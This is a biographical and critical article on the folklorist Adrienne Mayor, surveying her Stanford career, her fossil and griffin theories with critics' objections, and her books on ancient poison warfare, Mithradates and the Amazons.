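# Adrienne Mayor: Career and Work of a Historian of Ancient Science

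## From independent writer to Stanford research scholar

Adrienne Mayor (born April 22, 1946) is an American folklorist and historian of ancient science. She studies what ancient people observed in nature and how they explained it, looking for traces of that knowledge in myths, legends and travelers' tales. Since 2006 she has been a research scholar in Stanford University's Classics department and its History and Philosophy of Science program. She has no doctorate, which is unusual for such a post. She worked as a copy editor and printmaker from 1980 to 1996 and had no academic affiliation when her first book came out in 2000.

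She has since written seven more books, on subjects including poisoned weapons, the Amazons, and Mithradates, a Black Sea king who fought Rome for decades. *Gods and Robots* (2018), on artificial beings in ancient myth, brought her into public discussion of artificial intelligence.

Mayor holds that a story full of gods or monsters can still preserve something that somebody really saw. In *Blog Post #34* (2021), an interview for Peopling the Past, a website about the ancient world, she said that some details in the old descriptions "could contain kernels of scientific reality", especially where a legend refers to physical evidence in nature. This claim covers only some details in some stories, so it gives a reason to investigate, but each case needs its own evidence.

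### Minnesota, Athens and the first articles

Mayor studied at the University of Minnesota, where she combined classics, folklore and the history of science. She told Sarah Bond (2018), in an interview for the Society for Classical Studies, that she was mostly looking for stories to illustrate in her artwork. According to AbeBooks' *Adrienne Mayor*, she also got special permission during the Vietnam War to take courses in the history of war from the ROTC, the campus officer training program. Some twenty years later she began writing for *MHQ: The Quarterly Journal of Military History*.

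Mayor began her research in earnest in Greece, where she lived in the early 1980s. In the library of the American School of Classical Studies in Athens, she studied vase paintings and read the Loeb editions, which print a Greek or Latin text with an English translation on the facing page. She collected odd details, mostly puzzling remarks about nature that scholars had overlooked or not convincingly explained. She also took her questions to the school's graduate students and fellows, including the future historian Barry Strauss, and told Bond that she still marvels at their patience. Her first articles, on "classical curiosities", appeared in *The Athenian*, an English-language magazine. On a notecard from those years, she described herself as "a classical Philip Marlowe with a library card", after Raymond Chandler's private detective.

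### Folk science, geomythology and classical folklore

Mayor was collecting examples of *folk science*, the ways people without modern scientific methods observed nature and explained what they saw. Her Stanford University department profile, *Adrienne Mayor*, describes her subject as folk-science "precursors, alternatives, and parallels to modern scientific methods". In the standard example, people around the Mediterranean kept finding enormous fossil bones and teeth and concluded that giants or monsters had once lived there. Their conclusion was wrong, but it was a genuine attempt to explain real fossils.

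*Geomythology* is the study of myths and legends that may record real geological events or fossil finds. Mayor's most recent book, *Mythopedia* (2025), collects 53 such tales. The Publishers Weekly review lists meteor strikes, disappearing lakes, and fish and frogs falling from the sky among the events behind them. One tale is about Budj Bim, a volcano in Australia, and Kirkus Reviews, drawing on the book, reports that this oral legend may be more than 36,000 years old. Geologists can date an eruption, but the date gives only the earliest time at which a story about it could have begun. People may have started telling the story much later, when the mountain's shape still suggested fire.

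*Classical folklore* means the popular beliefs, legends and oral traditions of ancient Greece and Rome, and also the study of them. One example is the belief that dolphins watched the sea for people to rescue, which appears in Mayor's 2022 collection *Flying Snakes and Griffin Claws*. *Ancient Outtakes*, a review in History Today, singles out this belief and praises Mayor for joining "cold facts and warm leaps of imagination".

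This last subject falls between two disciplines. Classicists know the texts, but they had not commented on many of the details Mayor noticed in Athens. Folklorists compare tales across cultures, but most of them work on living or recently recorded traditions. In 2000 Mayor published a "Bibliography of Classical Folklore Scholarship" in the journal *Folklore*, listing studies of Greek and Roman myth, legend and popular belief for folklorists. There was plenty of scholarship to list, which is evidence against any strong claim of neglect. But the two fields had too little contact, and the study of stories about nature suffered as a result.

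### Writing outside a faculty career

When Mayor's *The First Fossil Hunters* came out in May 2000, the Kirkus review of the same title called her "an unaffiliated folklorist". She had taken the idea to Princeton University Press herself. In the 2009 Nieman Storyboard interview *Adrienne Mayor on putting the story in history*, she recalled worrying at the time about trespassing on other people's specialties. She thought of herself as an investigative reporter and did a good deal of research before approaching any experts. Many of them had come across odd material they had no plans to use, and they were glad to give it to someone who would.

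Mayor's independence shaped her choice of subjects. She told Nieman Storyboard that a doctorate demands "a kind of specialization I never wanted to commit to", and she usually picks topics that nobody else has worked on. She had no academic job to lose, whereas a young classicist who needs the approval of other specialists to get a job would be taking a risk by writing about flying snakes or scorpion bombs.

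Mayor does not read Greek or Latin, and said in the same interview that she could not do her work without the work of specialists. This matters more for her work than for many kinds of history, because her arguments often depend on a single descriptive detail in an ancient author, and a translator's choice of word can determine whether the argument holds. The range of her work has also led to errors. Archaeology Magazine's review of *Fossil Legends of the First Americans* found her speculations fascinating but often hard to follow across so many fields, and pointed out some mistakes. She had used "Paleoindian", the archaeologists' term for cultures at the end of the last Ice Age, for all prehistoric American cultures, and had dated the Hiscock Site in New York to A.D. 100, when it is at least 10,000 years old.

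Mayor has had to write for general and academic readers at once. Popular reviewers have found "too many footnotes" in her books, she told Bond, while academic reviewers object to a "breezy" and "speculative" manner and to her use of unreliable ancient sources. She responds by documenting everything, so that critics can trace each claim, and by keeping technical material in the notes. But the German publisher of her Mithradates biography insisted on cutting the notes by half, and some German reviewers then complained that the documentation was deficient.

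She has also written for specialists alone. She and her colleagues had a paper accepted by *Hesperia*, the journal of the American School whose library she had used in the 1980s. The paper is about "nonsense" inscriptions, strings of letters on Greek vases that make no sense as Greek.

### The post at Stanford

Mayor began as a research scholar at Stanford in 2006, according to her contributor page at *Noema* magazine. By then she had published three books, and Felicia R. Lee had profiled her in *The New York Times* in "Digging in Folklore, Unearthing Science" (June 2004).

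A research scholar at Stanford does research but does not hold a professorship. Stanford University's *Policy and Procedures for Appointment and Promotion* places the rank among the academic staff, beside research scientist and research engineer. When Nieman Storyboard's interviewer suggested in 2009 that Mayor was a visiting professor, she replied, "I'm not a professor", and said she was at Stanford "solely on the basis of my scholarship".

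In that interview, Mayor called herself a visiting scholar, which Stanford University treats as a different position from research scholar. It defines visiting scholars as guests who pursue their own research. They need a doctorate or recognition as an expert in their field, as well as sponsorship from a school or department, and they do not receive staff pay or benefits. The Star Tribune's *Two with Minnesota roots are finalists* (2009) also calls her a visiting scholar, and IEEE Technology and Society Magazine called her a visiting scholar and affiliate in classics as late as 2023. Her department lists her as a research scholar in both Classics and History and Philosophy of Science, and that is the title to use. Neither title makes her a member of the faculty, though research scholars are staff rather than guests.

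At Stanford she had colleagues nearby. While working on the more speculative parts of the Mithradates biography, for example, she discussed the use of hypotheticals with the historian Ian Morris. But she did not become a conventional academic. Twelve years into the Stanford post, the note on her at the end of Bond's interview still introduces her as an independent folklorist. In 2018–19 she also held a Berggruen fellowship at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences.

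### Books and editions

Mayor has revised two of her books under new subtitles, so later dates for them in catalogs and biographies do not mark new works.

| First edition | Book | Later editions |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | *The First Fossil Hunters* (Princeton) | Revised 2011; reprint 2023 |
| 2003 | *Greek Fire, Poison Arrows & Scorpion Bombs* (Overlook) | Revised 2009 and 2022 (the latter from Princeton) |
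| 2005 | *Fossil Legends of the First Americans* (Princeton) | |
| 2009 | *The Poison King* (Princeton) | |
| 2014 | *The Amazons* (Princeton) | |
| 2018 | *Gods and Robots* (Princeton) | |
| 2022 | *Flying Snakes and Griffin Claws* (Princeton) | |
| 2025 | *Mythopedia* (Princeton) | |

The subtitle of *The First Fossil Hunters* was *Paleontology in Greek and Roman Times* in 2000 and became *Dinosaurs, Mammoths, and Myth in Greek and Roman Times* in 2011. *Greek Fire* began as a book on "biological and chemical warfare" and now has "unconventional warfare" in its subtitle. The evidence for its 2009 revision is a single author biography, Ancient Origins' *Adrienne Mayor*. The 2022 revision is more substantial. It covers more of the world than the 2003 text, as IEEE Technology and Society Magazine noted, and adds newer information on chemical weapons, poisons, heat rays and ancient ideas of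 fairness in war.

*The Poison King* was published in 2009, since it was already a finalist for a prize that October, though some lists, including the one at The Conversation's *Adrienne Mayor*, give 2010. Mayor and Marc Aronson wrote a children's book, *The Griffin and the Dinosaur* (National Geographic, 2014), about her idea that dinosaur fossils influenced the image of the griffin.

### Prizes

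Most of the honors belong to two books. *The Poison King* was a finalist for the 2009 National Book Award in nonfiction. Publishers Weekly's *National Book Award Finalists Announced* lists it with Greg Grandin's *Fordlandia* and Sean B. Carroll's *Remarkable Creatures*. The next year the book won the gold medal for biography in the Independent Publisher Book Awards, which are open only to independent authors and publishers (Independent Publisher, 2010). Princeton University Press's page for *The Poison King* also lists an honorable mention in the Association of American Publishers' 2010 PROSE Awards.

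*The Amazons* won the 2016 Sarasvati award for nonfiction, which the Association for the Study of Women and Mythology (ASWM) presents every two years for work on goddesses and mythology. ASWM's *"The Amazons" Wins 2016 Sarasvati Award for Nonfiction* (2016) praises the book's range of evidence, from Greek pottery to body tattoos. According to the digital library service Hoopla, the book was also shortlisted for the 2014 London Hellenic Prize and won a silver medal for world history in the 2015 Independent Publisher awards.

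These prizes are good evidence that Mayor writes well and that her research impressed the judges. Reviews by classicists and archaeologists are a better guide to whether a particular argument about Amazons or poisons is correct, and they are more divided.

### Popular writing and television

Besides her books, Mayor has written for magazines such as *History Today*, *Natural History* and *Foreign Affairs*, and she contributed regularly to the history of science website *Wonders and Marvels* from 2011 to 2017. Her books have been translated into more than a dozen languages. Mayor notes in the new preface to *Greek Fire* that the book has influenced international summits on biosecurity, which the Bryn Mawr Classical Review also mentions in its review of *Greek fire, poison arrows, and scorpion bombs* (2024).

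Since 2003, Mayor has advised makers of documentaries for the History, Discovery and Smithsonian channels, the BBC and others. She works mostly behind the camera, suggesting storylines, checking scripts and finding experts to interview. One History Channel team wanted to re-create a Spartan fire attack of 429 BC by throwing lumps of sulfur onto a pine bonfire in a public park. Mayor had to explain that the resulting sulfur dioxide would be as deadly today as it was then.

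Mayor told Bond that she tries to avoid on-camera interviews because directors can edit a speaker's remarks without asking. She regrets supplying historical background on ancient plagues to *Ancient Aliens*, a History Channel series about extraterrestrial visitors. Clips from such programs are therefore weak evidence of her views, and her books and their notes are more reliable.

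## Fossils and the griffin

*The First Fossil Hunters* (2000) argues that Greeks and Romans found the bones of extinct animals and took them for the remains of giants and heroes. More famously, it argues that dinosaur fossils inspired the griffin, a creature with an eagle's head and wings on a lion's body. The evidence is much stronger for the first claim. Several ancient writers describe giant bones, but no ancient account of griffins mentions bones, so Mayor had to infer the link to dinosaurs from geography and anatomy.

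### The bones of giants

Pausanias, a Greek travel writer of the second century AD, describes a find at Rhoeteum, near Troy, where the Greeks placed the grave of the hero Ajax. The sea had washed out the beach and uncovered a jumble of big bones. An eyewitness told Pausanias that Ajax's kneecaps were the size of the discus boys threw in the pentathlon. In *A Time of Giants and Monsters*, Mayor (2000) estimates that this discus was five or six inches across and suggests that the bones came from a rhinoceros or a mastodon, an extinct relative of the elephant, from about eight million years ago. Both have left fossils in the region.

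The island of Samos offers a similar case. Ancient writers told of the Neades, huge beasts whose shouts split the earth, and reported that the islanders still displayed their bones. In a review for *Palaeontologia Electronica*, the paleontologist Norman MacLeod (2000) noted that mastodon fossils do occur on Samos. Bones of this kind also reached Rome. According to the biographer Suetonius, the emperor Augustus decorated his villa on Capri with the bones of "huge sea monsters and wild beasts", which people called the bones of the giants. Suetonius himself evidently thought the bones came from animals.

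Mayor's contribution was to check ancient reports of giants' bones against the geology. The paleontologist Richard Fortey (2000), writing in the *London Review of Books*, found that wherever an ancient author records such bones, the local rocks still yield fossils that could explain the report, and called this "a considerable achievement". The match is persuasive because the ancient writers already mention bones, so Mayor only had to show that suitable ones were there.

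Pictures are rarer. A Greek vase of about 550 BC, now in Boston, shows Herakles shooting arrows at the Monster of Troy, a toothy head sticking out of a cliff. Fortey could not see why an artist would paint it that way without a fossil skull as a model. The head somewhat resembles *Samotherium*, an extinct giraffe, though Fortey admitted that any good paleontologist could list differences.

Some of the finders estimated the size of the whole being from a thigh bone by assuming human proportions. The Roman-era author Phlegon of Tralles concluded from giant bones that nature was running down and people were shrinking. This folk science included measurement and a general theory, but Aristotle and the other major philosophers hardly mention the bones. Mayor suggests that they ignored the bones as anomalies that did not fit their classifications, which Fortey thought plausible but not entirely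 convincing. MacLeod objected to Mayor's attack on the historian Martin Rudwick, who dates the start of paleontology to 1565. After rereading Rudwick, MacLeod found his treatment of the ancients less dismissive than Mayor implies.

Tales of Times Forgotten's *Were Mythical Creatures Inspired by Fossils?* (2020) accepts that people in antiquity found fossils but argues that they usually fitted them to creatures they already believed in. Ajax, for example, was famous long before the sea opened the beach at Rhoeteum and people there gave his name to bones they could not otherwise explain. In 1914 the Austrian paleontologist Othenio Abel linked the one-eyed Cyclopes to dwarf elephant skulls, which have a single large nasal opening in the middle. He claimed that the philosopher Empedocles had already made the connection. Mayor rejected that claim, because the Greeks of Empedocles' day did not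 know elephants, but she took up the general idea. Early Greek art gives it little support, since it shows Cyclopes as large men without tusks or misshapen heads.

Mayor herself writes in the 2011 edition that not all myths of monsters or giants have to do with fossils. She gives the example of Scandinavia, which is full of dragon stories but is thought to have no fossils.

### Gold, nomads and *Protoceratops*

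The griffin idea goes back to a 1989 article by Mayor in *Cryptozoology*, a journal about animals known only from reports. She wanted classicists and cryptozoologists to study ancient animal reports together and called the method "paleocryptozoology". Hill (2024) points out in *The many degrees of freedom of the griffin* that the name never caught on in academia. In 1993 she and Michael Heaney, of the Bodleian Library in Oxford, developed the idea in a two-part article in the journal *Folklore*. It then became the first chapter of *The First Fossil Hunters*.

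Some of the evidence came from the Altai Mountains, where the archaeologist Sergei Rudenko had opened the tombs of ancient nomads. According to the Geophysical Institute at the University of Alaska, the tombs held gold objects decorated with griffins, and one well-preserved body had griffin tattoos. Mayor asked paleontologists which fossils were common in the region. The most common dinosaur in the Gobi Desert is *Protoceratops*, a plant-eater about two meters long that lived 75 to 71 million years ago. It had four legs, a large hooked beak and a bony frill at the back of the skull.

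Mayor argues that Scythian nomads looking for gold in Central Asia crossed desert where white *Protoceratops* skeletons weathered out of red rock. In her account, they saw what looked like a four-legged bird and took the broken frill, or perhaps a shoulder blade, for a wing. Fossil nests and young animals suggested to them a parent defending its brood. Because there was gold in the same region, they came to believe that the creature guarded it.

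The story then traveled west. By his own account, the Greek poet Aristeas visited the Issedonians, a people of Central Asia, around 675 BC and heard from them about griffins that fought the one-eyed Arimaspeans for gold. Later Greek writers drew on Aristeas. The earliest surviving description is in *Prometheus Bound*, a tragedy traditionally attributed to Aeschylus, where the griffins are "sharp-beaked, barkless hounds of Zeus" and live near a stream flecked with gold. A little later, Ctesias placed them in the mountains of India and described them as four-footed birds as large as wolves, with the claws of lions, red breast feathers and black feathers elsewhere. By about AD 200, writers had added nests, useless membranous wings, and miners who worked at night to avoid the animals.

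The second half of the *Folklore* article, *Who Were the Arimaspeans?*, builds a further conjecture on the first. Heaney (1993) assumed that dinosaur fossils had inspired the griffin, and reasoned that the Issedonians, faced with a field of dead griffins, needed to explain who had killed them and blamed neighbors they never met. Heaney identified these neighbors with the almas, the hairy wild people of Mongolian folklore, and derived the modern name from the ancient one. Heaney conceded that this derivation has to span two and a half thousand years, while the known history of Mongolian sounds covers only eight hundred.

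Paleontologists were delighted with Mayor's griffin theory. Fortey liked that it explained several separate observations at once, and MacLeod called it a "stunning triumph". The American Museum of Natural History told visitors in an exhibit text, *Griffin Bones*, that people could regularly see *Protoceratops* fossils eroding out of hillsides for thousands of years. Scholars of ancient griffin art, who knew the griffin better than most of the people praising the theory, took much less notice of it. Witton (2016), in *Why Protoceratops almost certainly wasn't the inspiration for the griffin legend*, looked at recent papers on the subject and found none that mentioned the idea.

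### The origin of the image

In 2024, Mark Witton, a paleontologist at the University of Portsmouth, and his colleague Richard Hing published a paper in *Interdisciplinary Science Reviews* that the University of Portsmouth (2024) calls the first detailed assessment of Mayor's claims. They rejected every step of her argument. Some of their objections concern where the griffin's shape came from, and others concern the Greek stories about gold.

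The main problem with a fossil origin for the griffin's shape is the dates. Griffins appear in Egyptian and Middle Eastern art in the fourth millennium BC, with an early example from Susa in what is now Iran, and were common across the Near East by the third millennium. They became popular in Greece around the eighth century BC, well over two thousand years after the Susa example, when Greek artists were borrowing heavily from Near Eastern models. The art does not spread outward from Central Asia as the fossil theory would require.

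Mayor and Heaney knew about the older griffins and wrote in 1993 that "we have no way of knowing what kind of folklore, if any" went with them. This is a fair point about the stories, but it doesn't explain the pictures. The geologist Walter Friedrich, who admired the book, wished in Times Higher Education that Mayor had mentioned a wall painting on the Greek island of Thera in which a griffin chases a stag. The painting is awkward for her argument because it is roughly nine centuries older than the journey of Aristeas.

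The anatomy also counts against the theory. Witton noted that many ancient griffins have a lion's muscles, mane, padded toes and slender upturned tail, and that most have a toothless beak. *Protoceratops* had rows of cheek teeth, blunt claws and a deep tail that could not curve upward much. Its frill, the supposed source of the griffin's wings, grew backward from the skull, even in the very young, while a griffin's wings sit on its shoulders. Some griffins have no wings, so the theory would also need an explanation for the missing frill. An artist who knew eagles and lions could have invented the griffin without seeing a fossil.

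These objections refute any claim that *Protoceratops* gave the griffin its original form, but they leave a smaller claim open. The Greeks could already have known the image from the Near East, then heard a nomads' tale about beaked, four-legged guardians of gold and concluded that these were griffins. A Greek sculptor would still have carved the familiar lion with an eagle's head, so neither the griffins of Susa nor the lion's mane counts against this version.

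### The Greek stories about gold

The smaller claim depends on gold seekers having found the dinosaur's fossils. Mayor's maps show fossil beds of the right general age across Central Asia, and Fortey accepted that the bones and the gold lie in the same areas. But *Protoceratops* fossils come from a few places in southern Mongolia and across the Chinese border. When Witton plotted these sites on the map from the 1993 article, they lay several hundred kilometers east of the nearest gold deposits. Witton told Smaglik, in *Mythology Busters Debunk That Dinosaurs Inspired Ancient Griffin Folklore*, that any gold prospectors who found the fossils there were "way off course".

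Mayor had suggested that desert storms might carry gold to the fossil beds, but nobody has reported gold beside *Protoceratops* bones in the century since the dinosaur was discovered. Fossils of a different dinosaur might lie closer to the gold. A reader of Witton's 2016 post pointed out that the 2011 edition of Mayor's book also mentions *Psittacosaurus*, another beaked Asian dinosaur. But *Psittacosaurus* had no large frill to mistake for wings, and Witton replied to such suggestions that the theory still needs evidence that the right people encountered the right fossils at the right time.

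Nomads who did pass the fossil beds may not have seen much. Usually only a small part of an eroding skeleton shows at the surface, and Witton says that the rest is hard to remove from the rock even with modern tools and glues. An expedition in the 1920s collected a hundred or more animals, but its members were trained collectors looking for fossils, so their finds do not show that nomads would have seen much. This objection is weaker than the one about distance, though, because the same series of expeditions photographed a *Protoceratops* skull weathering out of an outcrop, and a beaked skull alone might have inspired a story.

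A more serious difficulty is that the griffin accounts describe living animals with colored feathers, at war with one-eyed men, whereas Pausanias and Suetonius describe bones. Neither the feathers nor the war could come from a skeleton without much invention. The nests prove little, since Greeks could watch birds and mammals care for their young at home, and Witton knows of no evidence that ancient people ever found dinosaur eggs. The sources also derive largely from Aristeas, whose account of his travels mixes real places with marvels, so the several Greek authors who repeat the tale are not independent witnesses.

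Hill considers the link "probably a reach too far" but holds that nobody can rule it out, because storytellers borrow from everywhere. That is true, but the same argument applies equally to many other animals. The gap between the fossils and the gold removes the main reason for preferring *Protoceratops*, leaving the theory possible but without direct evidence. Mayor does not appear to have published a reply to Witton and Hing.

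### Fossil legends in the Americas

For *Fossil Legends of the First Americans* (2005), Mayor could use living traditions as well as old texts, from Spanish missionary records of Aztec and Inca lore to present-day oral histories. Her main opponent was George Gaylord Simpson, one of the best-known paleontologists of the twentieth century. Simpson wrote in 1942 that the continent's abundant fossil bones were not widely known to Native Americans, who seldom remarked on them. He dismissed their discoveries as "casual finds without scientific sequel".

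Mayor answered with archaeological evidence of fossil collecting, historical accounts of people who knew the bones well, and legends from across the American West. At Paquimé, a prehistoric trading center in northern Mexico, archaeologists found a storage room filled with fossils. *Legendary Bones*, Powell's (2005) review in *Archaeology* magazine, agreed that she had shown that many Native groups paid close attention to fossils and explained them through elaborate myths. Nearly all these myths assume that the world is far older than humankind. Powell's complaints were about execution, including a map that puts Paquimé in the wrong Mexican state.

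MacLeod's 2006 review of the book was much harsher, although MacLeod still called the griffin Mayor's most convincing case. MacLeod accepts that Native people led early scientists to fossil sites and recognized some fossils as the remains of living things. But MacLeod denies that this amounts to science, which in MacLeod's view requires a general explanation that other observations can test. By that standard, Simpson's phrase about "scientific sequel" is still correct, though he was wrong to claim that Native Americans barely noticed fossils.

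MacLeod's best example is the Monster Bear of the Seneca. In the legend, the bear appears to a young man in a dream, breaks off one of its teeth and gives it to him as a promise to stop preying on his people. Mayor wrote that the animal was "probably" the short-faced bear, a large predator of the Ice Age. North America had several kinds of bear at the time, and MacLeod found nothing in her account to connect the legend with a fossil. MacLeod thought Mayor followed the same procedure throughout the book, taking a legend, looking up the extinct animals of the area where the tribe lives today, and choosing a large or fierce one. Powell reads Mayor more generously on this point. For the "double-toothed bull" of Cheyenne legend, Mayor mentions both the short-faced bear and a giant piglike animal and does not choose between them.

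MacLeod also complained that Native views of fossils would interest few people outside Native American history, but that is a matter of taste and doesn't weaken Mayor's evidence. MacLeod did credit her with collecting many previously unrecorded legends.

### From fossils to other natural events

*Mythopedia* extends the method from fossils to volcanoes, earthquakes and other natural events, but one of its tales returns to dinosaurs. West African tales describe the Jobar, a gigantic creature that died in a flash flood. Kirkus Reviews reports that the discovery of a new sauropod, one of the huge long-necked dinosaurs, "confirmed" the tales in 1997. That word is too strong, because sauropods died out tens of millions of years before people existed, and nobody can have remembered the animal or the flood. If the legend does go back to the dinosaur, it began with people who found the bones in the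 desert and tried to work out how such a large animal had died there.

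## Poison weapons, Mithradates and the Amazons

After her work on fossils, Mayor wrote *Greek Fire, Poison Arrows & Scorpion Bombs* (2003), a history of poison, disease, animals and fire as weapons in antiquity. *The Poison King* (2009) is a biography of Mithradates, who experimented with poisons, and in *The Amazons* (2014) she looks for real women behind the Greek stories of female warriors. Legends about plagues and warrior queens are harder to check than legends about giant bones, which can lead to a fossil bed that a geologist can examine. Critics of these books mostly object to what Mayor does where physical evidence is lacking.

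### Poison, plague and fire

Mayor wrote *Greek Fire* to challenge the belief that ancient armies fought fairly and that poison and germs corrupted warfare only in modern times. In her words, "there never was a time innocent of biological warfare". She consulted some fifty ancient authors, by Alex Roland's count in *Technology and Culture* (2005), and used Greek, Roman, Indian, Chinese and African accounts. Her examples include poison arrows, fouled water and beehives flung over city walls.

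Her first chapter starts with the myth of Heracles, who kills the Hydra, a many-headed serpent, and dips his arrows in its venom. The arrows later turn up in the Trojan War. The stories describe black, festering wounds like those snakebites can cause, so Mayor infers that the storytellers knew what venom does. The Scythians, nomads of the steppes around the Black Sea, used poison arrows and wore small cups on their belts, which she suggests held the poison. She cites vase paintings in which, she says, the goddess Athena holds out a vial to catch the Hydra's venom. The Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *Greek fire, poison arrows, and scorpion bombs* found that in one such painting the "vial" is the end of Heracles' scabbard, not something Athena is holding. The mistake does not affect the evidence for Scythian poison arrows, but it leaves the belt cups unexplained.

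Hans van Wees, a historian at University College London, reviewed the book for *American Scientist* in 2004. He agreed with Mayor's main point that ancient war was not the ritualized affair that many scholars, including her husband, Josiah Ober, had imagined. He also found the chapters on snake venom and plant poisons convincing. But he distrusted many of the tricks with food and animals, because they appear only in collections of military stratagems from the first and second centuries AD, which credit famous men of the past with what are probably late inventions. Mayor dates one of these stories, about a woman who tricks the enemy into eating poisoned meat, to about 1000 BC. She also credits Alexander the Great with several schemes based on the *Alexander Romance*, which van Wees considers about as historical as the average tale of King Arthur.

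The chapter on plague is the weakest. In several ancient stories, trespassers disturb a temple's treasures and release an epidemic. Mayor proposes that some temples really stored infectious material, and that the Ark of the Covenant in Jerusalem may have held a cloth carrying plague germs or insects. Van Wees noticed that the last sentence of a long endnote undoes the Jerusalem case, since plague did not break out until nine years after the Roman commander Titus destroyed the Temple. His simpler explanation for such stories was that people believed gods sent epidemics to punish sacrilege, so they connected a plague with an earlier offense against a temple.

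Brian DeLuca, in *Library Journal* (2003), found the book's modern terms "anachronistic" and its case for ancient biological warfare unconvincing. Richard Stoneman, in *The Classical Review* (2005), thought it should be "widely read" and praised its range of sources, especially those from India. Both can be right, because a wide range of sources can show that many peoples used poison in war without showing that they had any idea of biological weapons as we understand them. Mayor concedes that many of her stories are not strictly biological or chemical warfare, and she asks for a wider definition. DeLuca's objection is stronger for disease than for poison arrows, which fit almost any definition. In the *Iliad*, the god Apollo sends a plague on the Greek army. Mayor writes that this "definitely reveals" a desire and intention to wage germ warfare, but the poem describes a god answering his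 priest's prayer.

Her claim about honor also needs some adjustment. By her own account, people in antiquity thought it shameful for an attacker to poison water but acceptable for a defender. They had rules, and armies broke them or found excuses. Mayor sees a parallel with modern governments, which say they develop biological weapons only for defense.

### Mithradates from the Pontic side

One victim in *Greek Fire* is the Roman general Pompey, whose army could not fight after eating hallucinogenic honey. Pompey was also the last Roman general to fight Mithradates VI of Pontus, a kingdom on the southern shore of the Black Sea. Mithradates inherited the throne at fourteen, after his mother poisoned his father, according to the Kansas City Public Library's notice of a talk by Mayor. He fled into exile, returned to take power, and had 80,000 Roman citizens killed in 88 BC. He fought three wars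 against Rome and died in 63 BC.

Most of the surviving accounts of Mithradates come from his enemies. *Peter Stothard on 'The Poison King'* credits Mayor with trying to rescue the king's reputation from them, though with "often frail" ancient material. She tries throughout the book to present events as Mithradates would have seen them. She interprets the massacre of 88 BC, for example, as partly a gesture of solidarity with Rome's Italian allies, who were then in revolt. Arthur Keaveney, a biographer of the Roman general Lucullus, doubted this in his 2010 review for the Bryn Mawr Classical Review. The enemies' accounts do need correcting, but their hostility is not evidence that Mithradates had any particular friendlier motive.

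Where the sources leave gaps, Mayor reconstructs what might have happened. She describes at length the country through which the young Mithradates would have traveled in exile, and even what the Roman general Sulla's fingers may have looked like. Keaveney questioned whether the exile was as she describes it and saw little value in describing Sulla's fingers.

According to HistoryNet's review, Mithradates poisoned enemies and members of his own family, and took poison himself to try to become immune. Mayor treats this as practical knowledge that kept him alive, letting him foil assassins and remove rivals. People can develop tolerance to some poisons but not others, so the story is possible, though nobody can now establish what he could have survived. The Greek historian Appian writes that the king took poison to kill himself, that it failed because he had long protected himself against it,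 and that an officer killed him at his request. In her boldest reconstruction, Mayor adds another ending, in which Mithradates escapes and rides away. Keaveney called this ending "rather wistful" and preferred the few pages in which Mayor considers whether the king had a personality disorder.

An alternative ending does little harm, because readers can see that it is hypothetical. Invented detail in the main narrative is harder to separate from what the sources report. Keaveney also listed factual errors, most of them about Romans, noting, for example, that Marius was not consul in 88 BC and that Sulla did not destroy Athens. These errors are easier to correct than a guess about Pontus, because far more evidence survives for the Roman side.

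Laurence Totelin, a historian of ancient medicine who reviewed the book for *Isis*, also found small errors but approved of the bibliography and recommended the book as an introduction. In a passage that Princeton University Press quotes, Totelin expected newcomers to "fall in love with Mayor's Mithradates" and then turn to other studies for "more sober" accounts. Jeroen Wijnendaele, in the *Melbourne Historical Journal* (2012), found the book entertaining but its passages on poison "repetitive". HistoryNet disputed Mayor's claim to have written the first full-scale biography in well over a century. Philip Matyszak had published one the same year, and it appears in her bibliography.

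### Horsewomen of the steppes

Mithradates appears again in *The Amazons* with his companion Hypsicratea, in what Mayor considers an ideal marriage of equals. The Amazons of Greek myth were warrior women who fought Heracles, Theseus and Achilles. Mayor argues that the stories came largely from reports of real steppe nomads, whose women rode, hunted and fought beside men. Llewellyn-Jones (2014), in *The Amazons*, describes her evidence as ranging from Greek myths and Athenian pots to skeletons from Central Asia.

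The Greeks connected Amazons with this region. The historian Herodotus tells of Amazons who paired off with young Scythians, though Romm notes in *Hot Flanks and Her Sisters* that Herodotus also gives a Scythian name for them, which he translates as "man-killers". Mayor accepts that the Amazons rode horses and used bows but rejects the more lurid details. The idea that they removed a breast came from a false Greek derivation of their name. Hundreds of skeletons from the steppes show no pattern of injuries that would support the rumor that they crippled their baby boys.

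According to Hall (2015), in *Pale riders*, most classicists had for several decades regarded the Amazon as an invention of Greek men, the reverse of a proper wife who stayed indoors and obeyed her husband. Hall, a professor of classics, thinks archaeology has refuted this. She cites a grave of the fifth century BC at Ak-Alakha, in the Altai Mountains, where the Pazyryk people buried a man and a young woman with their weapons, horses and trousers. At Sampula in northwestern China, in 1984, researchers found 133 male and female nomads in a mass grave of the first or second century BC. Hall says they had died in combat. They wore patterned trousers, and some had caps with earflaps like those of Amazons in Greek art.

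The Ak-Alakha grave is better evidence than Sampula for women who fought, provided that the excavators sexed the younger skeleton correctly. The figure of 133 for Sampula covers both sexes, and a woman who died in a battle or massacre was not necessarily a fighter. One trouser leg from Sampula shows a centaur blowing a war trumpet. Hall notes that the trumpet looks like those of Amazons in Greek art, but the centaur is also Greek, and by that date Alexander's conquests had carried Greek art far into Asia. The trousers may therefore show that Greek images had spread east.

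Neither site can have inspired the first Amazon stories, which were already circulating by the time of the *Iliad*. Graves closer to the Greek world are more useful evidence. *Making Sense of Nonsense Inscriptions Associated with Amazons and Scythians* (Mayor, Colarusso and Saunders, 2014), a study of vase inscriptions, points to Scythian graves of armed men and women from the sixth to the third centuries BC. The hats, patterned trousers, boots and quivers in those graves match those on Athenian vases. Greek painters evidently knew something about steppe clothing, though they used much of the same costume for Persians.

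Mayor also argues that *Amazones*, in Homer's phrase *Amazones antianeirai*, originally named a whole people, men included, because it lacks the expected feminine ending. However, the adjective *antianeirai*, "equals of men", is feminine. Mayor compares this to the English habit of calling any cat "she", but it is simpler to suppose that Homer meant women.

### Names in "nonsense" writing

Athenian vases carry more than 1,500 "nonsense" inscriptions, about a third of the known writing on them. Scholars have explained these as decoration, jokes, or the work of painters who could not write. In their *Hesperia* paper, Mayor, David Saunders and John Colarusso asked whether some of them might be foreign words. Saunders was a curator at the Getty Museum, and Colarusso is a linguist at McMaster University in Canada who specializes in languages of the Caucasus.

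Mayor and Saunders chose about twenty vases that show Scythians or Amazons beside nonsense writing. Most of the vases also have readable Greek, so their painters could write. Mayor and Saunders sent Colarusso the inscriptions three or four at a time, without pictures, and asked whether the sounds matched any language he knew. He found meanings in the inscriptions on twelve vases, which date from about 550 to 450 BC. He identified most of the words as early forms of Circassian, Abkhazian or Ubykh, three related languages of the northwestern Caucasus.

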